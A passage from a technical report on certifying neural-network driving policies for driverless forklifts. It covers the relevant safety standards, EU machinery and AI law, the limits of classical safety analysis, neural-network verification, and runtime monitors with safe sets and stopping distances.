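For class II, TR 5469 divides the AI system into three stages: acquiring data, deriving a model from the data and producing outputs. At each stage, the developer chooses the properties that matter for the application, such as robustness to unusual inputs, and then chooses the methods and acceptance criteria for demonstrating them. For a function that detects people, the developer calculates the test set size from the target failure rate and the required statistical confidence. After approval, incident records from the field provide further evidence and new test scenarios.

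The developer also needs a requirement to test against. An annex of TR 5469 gives the example of detecting all pedestrians, a goal that is hard to specify completely because somebody has to think of every case, such as a person in a wheelchair. The annex cites IEC 61496, the standard for protective equipment that detects people, as a partial solution. That standard breaks detection into measurable functions, such as requiring a certain number of pixels or measurements to return a value within a given tolerance. A developer can also apply such a requirement to a neural network, but it specifies only the measurement and leaves open whether the chosen pixels capture every way a person can appear.

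Under TR 5469, a system needs the same level of functional safety with or without AI. The boundary between class II and class III depends on whether sufficient methods exist, but TR 5469 sets no numerical threshold for this, so two assessors could put the same network in different classes. If a network has two inputs and each can take 1,000 values, a developer can check all million combinations. That is impossible for the Toyota forklift policy, which has 1,029 inputs, so its class would depend on how convincing the assessor found less complete evidence.

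### The truck's policy in the scheme

Suppose first that the manufacturer removes the truck's laser scanner and relies on the learned policy to brake for people. The policy is then at level A1. Because it is a deep network, it is in class II at best, so the manufacturer has to supply the additional evidence and freeze the network before use. If the assessor puts it in class III, there is no route to approval under TR 5469.

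A driving policy matches TR 5469's example of level C, an AI that increases or decreases the demand rate, which is how often the safety system has to act. If the policy heads towards people more often, the protective stop has to work more often, even when the scanner, safety controller and brakes are independent of the policy. The manufacturer would like to put such a policy at level D, where its class is irrelevant, but level D requires that the AI has no impact on the safety function.

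This effect can even appear in the PFH. The earlier calculation for the truck assumed a fixed failure rate for the contactors, but contactors wear with use, so engineers calculate their failure rate from the number of switching operations. If a retrained policy causes ten times as many protective stops, and the contactors switch for little else, their failure rate rises about tenfold. This raises the total for the scanner, controller and contactors from 9.2 × 10⁻⁸ to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. That is still low enough for SIL 2, but the network has changed the figure even though it is not part of the safety function.

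A manufacturer can make a reasonable case for level D by limiting the policy's effect on the protective stop. For example, an independent counter could take the truck out of service after ten protective stops in an hour, and the engineers could calculate the contactors' wear for that worst case. The definition of level D allows for this because it includes behaviour control as well as segregation. The manufacturer would also have to block the other ways described earlier that a policy can affect the protective stop.

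If the policy stays at level C and the assessor considers it class III, it cannot be approved under the table, even with a certified scanner. Applied this strictly, the scheme would exclude most deep networks from driving a truck, although the same scanner would be acceptable beside an erratic human-written program. TR 5469 presents the table only as an example of a classification, so an assessor can be less strict. Still, the independent monitor does not by itself remove the need for evidence about the policy. It may reduce that evidence to a few questions, such as how often the policy triggers the monitor and whether the policy can put the truck in a situation that the monitor cannot make safe.

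### Monitor, backup and supervision

TR 5469 favors an architecture that tolerates a failure over one that depends only on improving the AI. It describes three options, which designers can combine: a conventional backup that takes over when a detector finds a problem, a supervision function that limits commands to a safe range, and several networks whose outputs a voter compares.

In the arrangement with a backup, the learned policy normally drives while a runtime monitor checks it. If the monitor detects a potentially unsafe action, it switches to the fallback. The fallback can be a complete, conventionally designed controller that is less efficient than the policy, or just a power cut. For a truck, a power cut with spring-applied brakes is usually simpler.

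The monitor can check the policy's inputs, its outputs or the activity inside the network. An input check flags images unlike those in the training data, because nobody has tested how the network responds to them. When there are many inputs, simple limits on each one will probably miss some gaps in the training data, and small disturbances can cause errors even when an image looks ordinary. An output check can catch a bad command whether or not the image resembles the training data. Internal measures, such as the network's confidence, are useful only after careful calibration, since classifiers can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

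For all of these checks, the monitor has to intervene while the fallback controller can still reach a safe state, because a moving truck does not respond instantly. The truck in the earlier example needs 1.2 m to stop, so a monitor that recognises the danger at 0.8 m is too late, even if it is always right. TR 5469 therefore advises against relying on fixed limits on individual commands for machines with inertia, and refers to barrier functions, a control-theory method for calculating in advance when to intervene.

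The opposite error is to intervene too much. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict the AI until its behaviour just imitates the limiter. For instance, a warehouse that limited its trucks to 0.3 m/s everywhere would have little reason to buy a learned policy.

The monitor can use AI, but the developer then has to justify how independent it is of the policy. One method in TR 5469 is to train a smaller network on the main network's outputs and use it, with labelled data, to predict how far to trust those outputs. The smaller network could easily inherit the main network's blind spots. To reduce shared errors between networks, TR 5469 suggests using different development teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware.

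With a conventional monitor, the safety requirement moves to the monitor. In such designs, according to Klüver and colleagues, a deterministic monitor takes on the AI component's requirements as well as its own. The truck's scanner chain therefore has to meet PL d without any credit for how well the policy usually avoids people. TR 5469 does not explain how to make this argument for a particular monitor, and Hess and colleagues note that it highlights supervision functions but does not analyse how specific safety filters relate to functional safety.

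### The TS 22440 series

ISO and IEC are developing the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 as a successor to TR 5469, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, DIN's project entry for Part 1, that part contains requirements for processes, methods and architectures for the same three uses of AI as in TR 5469. Manufacturers are to use it with the applicable functional safety standard, so it would supplement IEC 61508. The guidance in Part 2 has the same scope, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. BSI describes the series as applying to every kind of AI unless a passage specifies otherwise, with particular detail on machine learning and some general material on how security threats affect safety.

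A blog post from the IET, a professional body for engineers, on a session at the European Robotics Forum 2026 says the draft's life cycle consists of fault analysis, mitigation, testing, statistical assessment of performance, and monitoring. The faults include insufficient or outdated data, limitations in the model's design and unexpected interaction with the surroundings. Developers must evaluate performance on representative data and give explicit confidence levels. The draft also includes an "AI monitor" that detects a decline in performance during operation, and supervision that allows people to intervene. If a network starts to miss people after the warehouse changes its lighting, the monitor may reveal this over several days, but the truck still needs a protective stop that works within 1.2 m to prevent a collision.

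The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is still in draft. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 in May 2024, according to its project record, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The latest recorded step for the series is the close of voting on a committee draft of Part 3 on 11 April 2026. The committee then has to resolve the comments and approve a final text before publication. Even once published, TS 22440 would not by itself give a presumption of conformity with EU law.

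### The Machinery Regulation and self-evolving behaviour

EU law instead determines which products an independent body, called a notified body, must examine. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Its Annex I has two lists, Part A and Part B. Draft minutes from the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, describe notified body involvement as "obligatory" for products in Part A. Manufacturers of Part B products can avoid using a notified body if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, as they can for listed products under the Directive.

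Two of the six entries in Part A concern machine learning. Item 5, as quoted in the European Parliament's summary, covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. Item 6 covers machinery with such systems built in, if they have not been placed on the market separately, and applies only to those systems. A truck manufacturer under item 6 therefore needs a notified body for the learned safety system, but not for the forks or the chassis.

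The manufacturer can choose one of three procedures. In the first, the notified body examines a representative truck, and the manufacturer then ensures that production matches it. In the second, the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's full quality assurance system. In the third, the notified body checks every truck, which is practical only for very small numbers.

The lists can change. The Machinery Expert Group (2025) recorded that member states had to submit accident data by 20 July 2025 and every five years afterwards. The Commission then has a year to analyse the data and propose amendments. It could therefore add or remove categories in response to accidents involving learned controllers, or to an absence of such accidents.

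### Whether a frozen network counts

The forklift policies described earlier do not learn while they drive, because their developers train them and fix their parameters before installation. The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is uncertain whether such a frozen network has it. In the ordinary sense of the term it does not, because its response to a given input does not change over time.

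*Self-evolving behaviour in machinery*, a post from the test house Intertek, gives a broader interpretation. Intertek considers a system's ability to adapt more important than when it learns, so a network with fixed parameters may qualify if its training enables it to respond flexibly to new inputs. In a longer post, Intertek (2025) includes reinforcement learning "even if 'frozen' post-training", arguing that the evolution happened during training and shows in operation.

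The purpose of the law gives this broader interpretation some support. When the Commission prepared the reform, one of its concerns was whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before selling a product. Freezing a network prevents it from changing, but does not show what it will do in every situation. The wording, however, favours the narrower interpretation. Every controller responds to new inputs, so if flexible responses were enough, nearly all machine learning would qualify and "self-evolving" would add almost nothing to the entry. Intertek, which sells conformity assessments, also has a commercial interest in the question.

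The Commission has not settled the matter. In April 2026, an editorial group was still drafting the official guide to the Machinery Regulation, according to the Machinery Expert Group. The available chapters, which explain the essential health and safety requirements of Annex III, are drafts, and IBF Solutions, a CE marking consultancy, cautions that they may change.

For some products, whether a frozen network falls under Part A makes little practical difference. If a company sells a camera with a frozen network as a separate device for detecting people, Part B covers it either way. The company could avoid a notified body only by fully applying harmonised standards that cover everything relevant, including the neural network. In April 2026, the Commission was still preparing its first decision to cite harmonised standards under the Machinery Regulation.

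Whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving matters much more for a truck manufacturer that develops the same detector in-house and builds it into the truck. The manufacturer does not place the detector on the market separately, and Annex I does not list driverless trucks themselves. If the network counts as self-evolving, item 6 applies and a notified body has to examine the detector. If it does not, the manufacturer can assess the same detector without outside examination. Because the interpretation is uncertain, consulting a notified body early is safer.

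A detector that continues to learn on the truck is the clearest case for Part A, and therefore for assessment by a notified body. TR 5469 offers no approach for such a detector, because it permits only offline learning at levels A1 to C. If the manufacturer instead issues weekly updates, engineers can test and freeze each version before installing it, but they still have to establish whether an existing approval covers the new version.

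### A policy outside the safety function

Both machine learning entries in Part A apply only to systems that ensure safety functions. If an independent scanner chain stops the truck and the policy only drives it, neither entry covers the policy, even if it continues to learn. This gives manufacturers a strong legal incentive to use an independent monitor. The policy is not exempt if the protective stop relies on it in any of the ways described earlier, such as for field selection or speed.

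The policy must still meet the essential requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These forbid the control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour, or with logic designed for varying levels of autonomy, from causing the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. This applies whether or not the control system performs a safety function. A truck manufacturer could meet this requirement with the graded function described earlier, which stops the truck when it leaves a permitted corridor.

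### How the AI omnibus changed the AI Act's role

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including some that are part of other regulated products. As originally adopted, it would have applied to such systems in machinery alongside the machinery legislation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", changed this from 27 July 2026 by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. Only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly to products in Section B, including the rule that determines whether a system is high-risk. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explanation by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, a manufacturer will in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

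The substantive requirements will return through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must adopt delegated acts (secondary legislation) that add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and robustness, and its rules on quality management, logs, post-sale monitoring and serious-incident reporting. Until harmonised standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use the relevant harmonised standards under the AI Act to obtain a presumption of conformity.

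The omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. Recital 7 excludes systems that "solely fulfil functions related to user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience". A policy that only moves pallets appears to fit this description. But the definition in Article 3 also covers components "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers the health and safety of persons". A policy whose failure could cause a collision with a person would seem to meet this condition, whatever its intended purpose.

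If an independent protective stop reliably prevents collisions, the manufacturer can also argue that a malfunction of the policy does not endanger anyone, although this argument would not cover falling loads. The AI Act's original classification rule also applies only if the product needs third-party conformity assessment under the listed legislation, and most driverless trucks do not. The classification of a truck with a learned safety system can therefore depend on the same unresolved question of whether the network's behaviour is self-evolving.

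The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, more than 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. Unless the Commission acts sooner, a truck sold in spring 2027 that uses a neural network to brake for people must meet the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements, but not yet the detailed ones on training data, human oversight and monitoring after sale.

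## Why neural policies resist traditional safety analysis

Somebody has to produce evidence that a learned safety function works, whether a notified body or the manufacturer examines it, but the usual methods for doing so fail on neural networks. The most common explanation, that networks are "non-deterministic", is only partly right.

### Four meanings of "non-deterministic"

*Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?*, a white paper from the automation equipment maker Omron, argues that AI cannot be part of a machine's safety-related control system because AI systems make stochastic decisions and functional safety requires deterministic ones. The argument groups together several properties that engineers have to handle separately: sampled actions, numerical and timing variation, continued learning, and responses that nobody can foresee.

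Some policies choose their actions partly at random. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026) describes a vision-language-action policy as a probability distribution over actions, given the camera images, the robot's own state and a written instruction. A model that generates movements as a series of tokens can draw each token from this distribution. A model that uses flow matching starts with random noise and transforms it into a movement. Given the same inputs, either model might steer left one time and right the next. The developer can prevent this by always taking the most probable token or always starting from the same stored noise.

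Networks that calculate a single action directly do not sample, but they can average conflicting demonstrations. If half of the human demonstrators passed a pillar on the left and half on the right, such a network may learn to steer between the two paths, straight into the pillar.

Numerical variation arises because computers round numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, evaluating 1 + 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. A graphics processor splits a network's sums among parallel units and may combine the partial results in a different order on each run. The differences are usually tiny, but they can push a score across the threshold at which a truck brakes.

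*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes how an annual competition for tools that prove properties of networks handled such differences. The organisers fixed the software versions and the platform, and did not penalise output discrepancies of up to 0.0001. A truck manufacturer can also fix the hardware, the software and the order of operations, though this usually slows the computation.

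Computing time also varies. In Oishi and Ito's forklift, most of this variation doesn't affect when the truck acts, because each computation takes about 100 milliseconds and the truck carries out the result on a fixed 200-millisecond schedule. A watchdog timer would handle the rest by stopping the truck when a result is late.

A policy that keeps learning on the truck may respond differently from one day to the next. Developers can prevent this by freezing the parameters, which TR 5469 already calls for in any AI that can affect a safety function.

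Freezing the network and fixing its arithmetic ensure that the same image always produces the same command, but they do not let anyone predict the command for an untested image. Even if each of the 1,029 inputs to Toyota's forklift policy could take only two values, there would be more than 10³⁰⁹ combinations to test.

Two copies of a frozen network that perform identical arithmetic will produce different outputs only if the hardware or its input has failed, so comparing them is a good hardware test. Omron objects that different outputs from two redundant copies of an AI system need not indicate a fault, but this does not hold for such networks. However, the copies will also agree when both overlook the same person.

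### Where the classical methods break

Engineers trace each requirement of a conventional program to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement, which exposes functions that nobody asked for. A neural network's parameters do not correspond to requirements, but a developer can partly replace the trace from requirement to code by linking a requirement such as "detect a person in dark clothing" to particular training and test images. Hess and colleagues point out that the safety argument then depends on whether the data is representative and sufficient. Rare situations can be the most dangerous, and data on them is expensive to collect.

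The backward trace is harder to replace. If everyone in the training images wears a high-visibility vest, the network may learn to brake for vests. It would pass every test with the same staff but might not brake for a visitor in a grey jacket, and a reviewer would find no line of code responsible for the failure.

Hess and colleagues also consider complete specifications infeasible in open environments such as road traffic. A warehouse is easier to control because the operator can keep the public out, keep the lighting constant and prescribe clothing. These rules shorten the specification, but the truck's safety then depends on people following them.

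In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each component can fail and what happens to the machine as a result. For example, a contactor can weld shut, which leaves the motor under power. The components of a neural network are its neurons and parameters, and these usually all work as intended when the network fails to detect a person. Engineers can instead treat the whole network as one component and list "fails to detect a person" as a failure mode. This identifies the effect, a truck that does not brake, and may lead them to add an independent stop, but it does not identify why the network fails or how often.

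A fault tree works backward from an accident to combinations of causes. Suppose a collision requires both that the policy overlooks a person, which happens once in 1,000 encounters, and that the scanner chain fails, which happens once in 10,000. If the two events are independent, they coincide once in 10 million encounters. But someone who leans out of a rack above the scanner's plane may also be in a posture that was missing from the training images. If both the policy and the scanner miss a person for this reason once in 100,000 encounters, the true collision rate is about a hundred times the calculated one. Engineers can add a branch for every shared cause they think of, but they do not know which visual conditions confuse the network.

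Code coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests execute. If the tests of a conventional braking program reach only 70% of its branches, the tester knows which branches still need testing. A network's program performs much the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single picture of an empty aisle can execute nearly all of the program.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Purdue University, includes some newer methods that search for failures by trying to exercise as much of the network's internal activity as possible. Complete coverage is still impractical, because even a network of 300 on-off neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. An input that produces a new pattern is also not necessarily dangerous.

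Diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that self-tests detect, remains useful for the computer hardware. The truck can regularly run the network on a stored picture with a known answer, and a wrong answer reveals damaged memory or a defective processor. When the network misses a person, there is no such signal, because the hardware has calculated the network's output correctly. Engineers also cannot calculate the share of the network's errors that a self-test would catch, because they would need to know the total, including errors nobody has found.

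### Why a hardware PFH does not measure the network's errors

A PFH covers only random hardware failures, so a computer with an excellent PFH can still run a network that overlooks everyone who crouches. How often the network makes such errors depends on what passes in front of the camera:

rate of dangerous errors = f₁ × p₁ + f₂ × p₂ + …

Here f is the number of times a condition occurs per hour, and p is the probability that the network overlooks a person under that condition. Suppose someone in dark overalls stands in front of a dark rack once every 10,000 hours, and the network overlooks one such person in 100. This condition contributes 10⁻⁶ dangerous errors per hour. If the company then issues dark overalls to all its staff, and the situation arises every ten hours, the contribution rises to 10⁻³ per hour, even though the truck and the network are the same.

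Omron's second, stronger argument is that functional safety calculations assume a constant probability of failure, whereas an AI system's error probability changes with the data it receives. A network therefore has no single failure rate valid at every site. A manufacturer could still try to measure the failure rate of one frozen network under specified conditions.

### How long a test without failures has to run

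If dangerous errors occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of observing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the tester has to run the test until this probability falls to 5%:

T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper end of SIL 2, this takes about 3 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 trucks that each work 16 hours a day needs about 188 days. For 10⁻⁷, the upper end of SIL 3, the fleet needs ten times as long, or just over five years.

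After one failure, the test can continue if the developer leaves the network unchanged, but showing that the network meets the 10⁻⁶ limit then requires about 4.7 million hours. A network also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million hours without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

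The calculation assumes that the test hours are representative of later operation. An hour in an empty aisle provides almost no evidence about whether a network brakes for people. If each truck meets a person once every 100 hours, 3 million test hours include only 30,000 encounters, which support a miss rate of at best one in 10,000 encounters. That is equivalent to 10⁻⁶ misses per hour at an equally quiet site, but only 10⁻⁴ at a site with an encounter every hour.

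It also assumes that the hours are independent. If the 1,000 trucks work in 20 warehouses, they pass the same racks and many of the same people every day. Suppose a condition that triggers a failure is either present in a warehouse or not, so each warehouse counts as a single trial. After 20 warehouses without a failure, as many as 14% of similar warehouses could still contain such a condition, at 95% confidence. More hours in the same 20 warehouses would not lower this figure.

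The test also needs a way to detect failures. A certified scanner chain can protect people during the test and record every stop that the network should have triggered but did not. The records would omit anyone whom both the network and the scanner miss.

Retraining undermines the evidence because it produces a new function. Changing the parameters to correct one error can introduce another, so the developer cannot automatically count the old version's operating hours toward the new one. With weekly updates, the fleet collects 112,000 hours per version. Even without a failure, those hours only support an upper limit of 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which is too high for SIL 1.

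A developer can run a new version of a neural network on recorded images and check whether its outputs have changed. This works reasonably well for a detector, but a driving policy that steers differently soon reaches positions from which nobody has recorded images.

### Proving properties of a network

Unlike a single test, a mathematical proof can cover every input in a region at once. Hess and colleagues note that IEC 61508 recommends formal methods, especially at higher SILs, so assessors already have a basis for accepting such proofs.

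A verification problem consists of a network, an input region and a condition on the output. For example, the braking command must exceed 0.9 for every distance below 1.2 m and every speed between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s. The simplest method works through the network layer by layer and calculates the smallest and largest value each neuron could produce. This is easy for common designs, in which a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative result with zero.

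The resulting bounds can be much too wide. Suppose two neurons both output the same speed reading, between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the simple method treats the two values as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1.

Better tools express the bounds as linear functions of the inputs, which preserves the connection between the two values. They also divide a problem into cases. Splitting x at 0.5, for instance, narrows the range in the example to between −0.5 and 0.5, even with the simple method. They continue until they prove the condition, find an input that violates it or run out of time. The number of cases can double with every neuron split.

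According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in the 2026 competition combined linear bounds with case splitting on graphics processors. Interest in the field is growing: eleven teams took part, compared with the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report for the previous year. The 2026 problems covered a wide range of networks:

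| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | The turn advice follows set rules over ranges of aircraft states |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The system never leaves a safe set |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
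| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays the same if one or more pixels change slightly |

Researchers, including some of the tools' developers, proposed these problems, and the tools did not necessarily solve all of them. Parameter count is also a poor guide to how much a proof covers, because some of the VGG16 problems involve changes to only one pixel.

Classifiers for tiny photographs, trained to resist small disturbances, give a better idea of what tools can prove. One network labelled 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the winning tool could also prove that the label stays correct if every pixel changes by up to 2/255, a barely visible difference. It ran out of time on 6.6%, after 1,000 seconds per image.

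A person who turns sideways changes the image far more than that. Another benchmark in the competition, for indoor robots, covers real camera movement, but only over distances such as 0.01 mm, which a truck moving at 1.5 m/s travels in about seven microseconds.

A verification tool needs a mathematical description of the input region, and nobody has one for "every image that contains a person". Proofs about images therefore usually cover only small neighbourhoods around particular photographs and leave out the images between them. Faster computers would help with larger disturbances, but they would not provide this description.

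Verification tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues list how many of each tool's results were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such result and solved 3,164 problems, while NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94 and solved 2,637. An assessor would therefore need evidence about the tool as well as the network. The organisers' long-term goal is for tools to produce proofs of their positive results, which a separate, much simpler program could then check.

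### Adding the truck and the camera

A network can satisfy a condition on each command and still fail to stop the truck in time, so closed-loop verification also includes the truck's motion. Forward reachability analysis, described in a survey by Manganaris and colleagues, starts with a set of possible states, such as all distances between 5.0 and 5.2 m at a given speed. It bounds the network's commands for this set, calculates every state the truck could reach one step later, and repeats the process. If none of these sets includes a collision, the truck is safe over the period analysed. Backward analysis starts with the collision and calculates which states could lead to it.

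Each step slightly overestimates the true set, and the errors accumulate, so the computed set may include collisions that cannot happen. According to Manganaris and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated these set-based methods mainly in small simulations of systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Many tools still cannot handle the transformers and diffusion models that newer robot policies use.

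Cameras make verification even harder. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that existing closed-loop tools assume a controller whose input is a short list of numbers, such as distance and speed. To verify a controller that uses a camera, these tools would need a formula for the image at every position, and no such formula exists. Researchers therefore train a second network to generate the images and verify the controller together with that network.

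*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) still called verifying controllers with such large inputs "computationally intractable". A year and a half later, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, completely solved a small case in which a simulated car has to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The controller receives the car's speed and a 32 × 32 pixel image, and updates the brake command 20 times a second.

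The researchers divided all distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. With an artificial greyscale camera from earlier work, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found collisions in the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. The best previous method had left 38% of the cells undecided.

There are many collisions, but most are unavoidable. The car can brake at no more than 7.9 m/s², so from roughly 31% of the grid even immediate full braking would be too late.

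For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues built their own artificial camera and decided more than 80% of the cells in 550 hours. They estimate that the whole grid would take about 3,600 hours. To make this feasible, they replaced the benchmark's attention-based network for estimating distance with a simpler convolutional one. In about ten hours of computing, the tool proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and 55 with an attention network of similar size. With an attention network as large as the original, which has 1.73 million parameters, it proved only 10 safe.

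That larger network estimated distances more than twice as accurately as the one that was easier to verify. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that Li and colleagues describe, has 7 billion parameters, about 4,000 times as many.

The guarantee applies only to the artificial camera. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their artificial camera on simulated images, and they have no formal guarantee connecting it to a real camera. The proof does not cover the glare of a low sun through a loading door if the artificial camera cannot generate it.

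The benchmark also has only two state variables, distance and speed. A person walking across the truck's path adds at least two more, sideways position and walking speed. With 100 steps for each variable, the grid would have 100 million cells. At the same average time per cell, the proof would take about 10 million hours on one processor. A method that uses large cells where the outcome is obvious would need far fewer cells, but the number still tends to grow steeply with each additional variable.

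### How far small networks help

A manufacturer can avoid many of these problems by using a small network with few inputs. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and receives five numbers that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. The original verification took between seconds and days per problem, while the 2026 competition allowed just under two minutes. The control benchmarks in the same competition are closer still to the problem of controlling a truck, because they include the equations of motion. A successful proof on these benchmarks covers every state in a bounded space, not just the states near a few examples.

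A truck could use such a network to set its maximum speed from the distance to the nearest object, the current speed, the steering angle and the fork height. If safety-rated sensors measure these four values, a tool could check the network for every combination of them. The manufacturer could repeat the proof after each retraining, possibly within hours, instead of waiting 188 days for new test evidence.

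The proof would still depend on the equations of motion. If they assume a dry floor, the truck may need more distance to stop on a wet one than the proof allows. The hardware would need its own PFH, and the assessor would have to accept both the tool and the specification. Engineers could often write such a speed limiter as ordinary code, so the manufacturer would need a good reason to train a network for it.

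Small networks help much less with driving from camera images, the task that makes learning attractive. Of the 1,029 inputs to Toyota's policy, 1,024 are numbers that an image-recognition network computes from two pictures. A verification tool could try to bound the steering command over ranges of these numbers, but nobody can specify which ranges correspond to a person two metres ahead.

For a policy like this, the manufacturer can still search for failures without trying to prove the policy safe. Manganaris and colleagues call this falsification, and say it scales better to realistic systems and needs fewer assumptions about the network. In the car example, random sampling of starting states and image conditions found most of the failing runs. Each failure gives the developer something specific to correct, but a search that finds none does not prove that the policy is safe.

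## How a runtime monitor is meant to carry the safety argument

If a manufacturer cannot show that a learned policy is safe, it can try to show that the truck stays safe whatever the policy commands. The assessor then examines the runtime monitor and the brake instead of the learned policy.

### The Simplex architecture

This approach is older than deep learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi developed the Simplex architecture at Carnegie Mellon University so that factories could replace control software without stopping production. Their 1995 paper, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describes a research department that improved a product's yield with a small process change. The line manager refused to install the change because the previous change to the control code had shut down the whole process.

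Simplex addresses this problem by combining two controllers that may give different outputs. An unverified high-performance controller normally runs the machine, a simpler verified controller stands by, and verified switching logic selects which one is in control. According to *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), the high-performance controller then needs neither formal verification nor certification. Having several copies of the program vote doesn't solve the problem, because the old version outvotes an upgrade installed on a minority of the copies, however good it is, and if the upgrade is on the majority, any bug in it wins the vote.

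Sha illustrates the reasoning in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in the list, but not add, change or delete any. They then check that the result is in order, which takes much less time than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is correct whichever fast program they use, and even if a person does the sorting in its place.

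A steering command is harder to check, because often nobody can say which command is correct. Sha's solution is for the monitor to reject a command only if it could take the machine to a state from which the verified controller can no longer recover. A truck's policy can therefore choose a needlessly long detour without triggering the monitor, as long as the truck can still stop in time.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its newer flight-control software normally flies the aircraft, but should keep it within the conditions that a second controller, based on the 747's older control laws, can handle. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the logic for switching between controllers the key challenge of a Simplex design, because engineers have to separate safe states clearly from unsafe ones.

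### Safe sets and the switching rule

Hess and colleagues express this separation mathematically. For a truck driving straight ahead, the state can be the distance d to the nearest obstacle and the speed v. In some states the truck has already hit something. In others, which they call potential collision states, it has not hit anything yet but a collision is unavoidable, as when the truck is half a metre from a rack at 1.5 m/s and cannot brake hard enough. They call the remaining states safe states.

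A safe set, written Ω, is a set of safe states with a property called robust invariance. If the truck starts in Ω and the fallback controller is in control, the truck stays in Ω indefinitely under every disturbance within stated bounds, which might cover the slope of the floor and the weight of the load. The guarantee holds for the worst combination of disturbances within these bounds, but does not apply outside them.

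The simplest safety filter then follows one rule:

command = the fallback's command, if the state is on the boundary of Ω; otherwise the policy's command

The proof requires no information about the policy. The policy can command anything while the truck is inside Ω, because the truck would have to cross the boundary to leave, and the fallback takes over there. The size of the network makes no difference, which makes the method attractive for policies that no verification tool can handle.

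### When the truck has to brake

Suppose a loaded truck reacts in 0.3 seconds and then brakes at 1 m/s², more gently than the truck in the earlier examples. Its stopping distance is:

s(v) = 0.3 × v + v² / (2 × 1)

From 1.5 m/s, the truck travels 0.45 m before the brakes act and 1.125 m while braking, a total of 1.575 m. From 2 m/s, it needs 2.6 m, so increasing the speed by a third increases the stopping distance by 65%. The safe set contains every state in which d is at least the stopping distance s(v).

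| Speed | Stopping distance at 1 m/s² | Stopping distance at 0.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.40 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.80 m | 1.30 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.575 m | 2.70 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 2.60 m | 4.60 m |

The protective field of a laser scanner is a simple version of this safe set. The field's length marks the boundary, and a truck that switches fields as its speed changes approximates the curve in steps. With a single field of 2.6 m, a truck travelling at 1.5 m/s would stop for a rack 2 m ahead even though it had more than 40 cm to spare.

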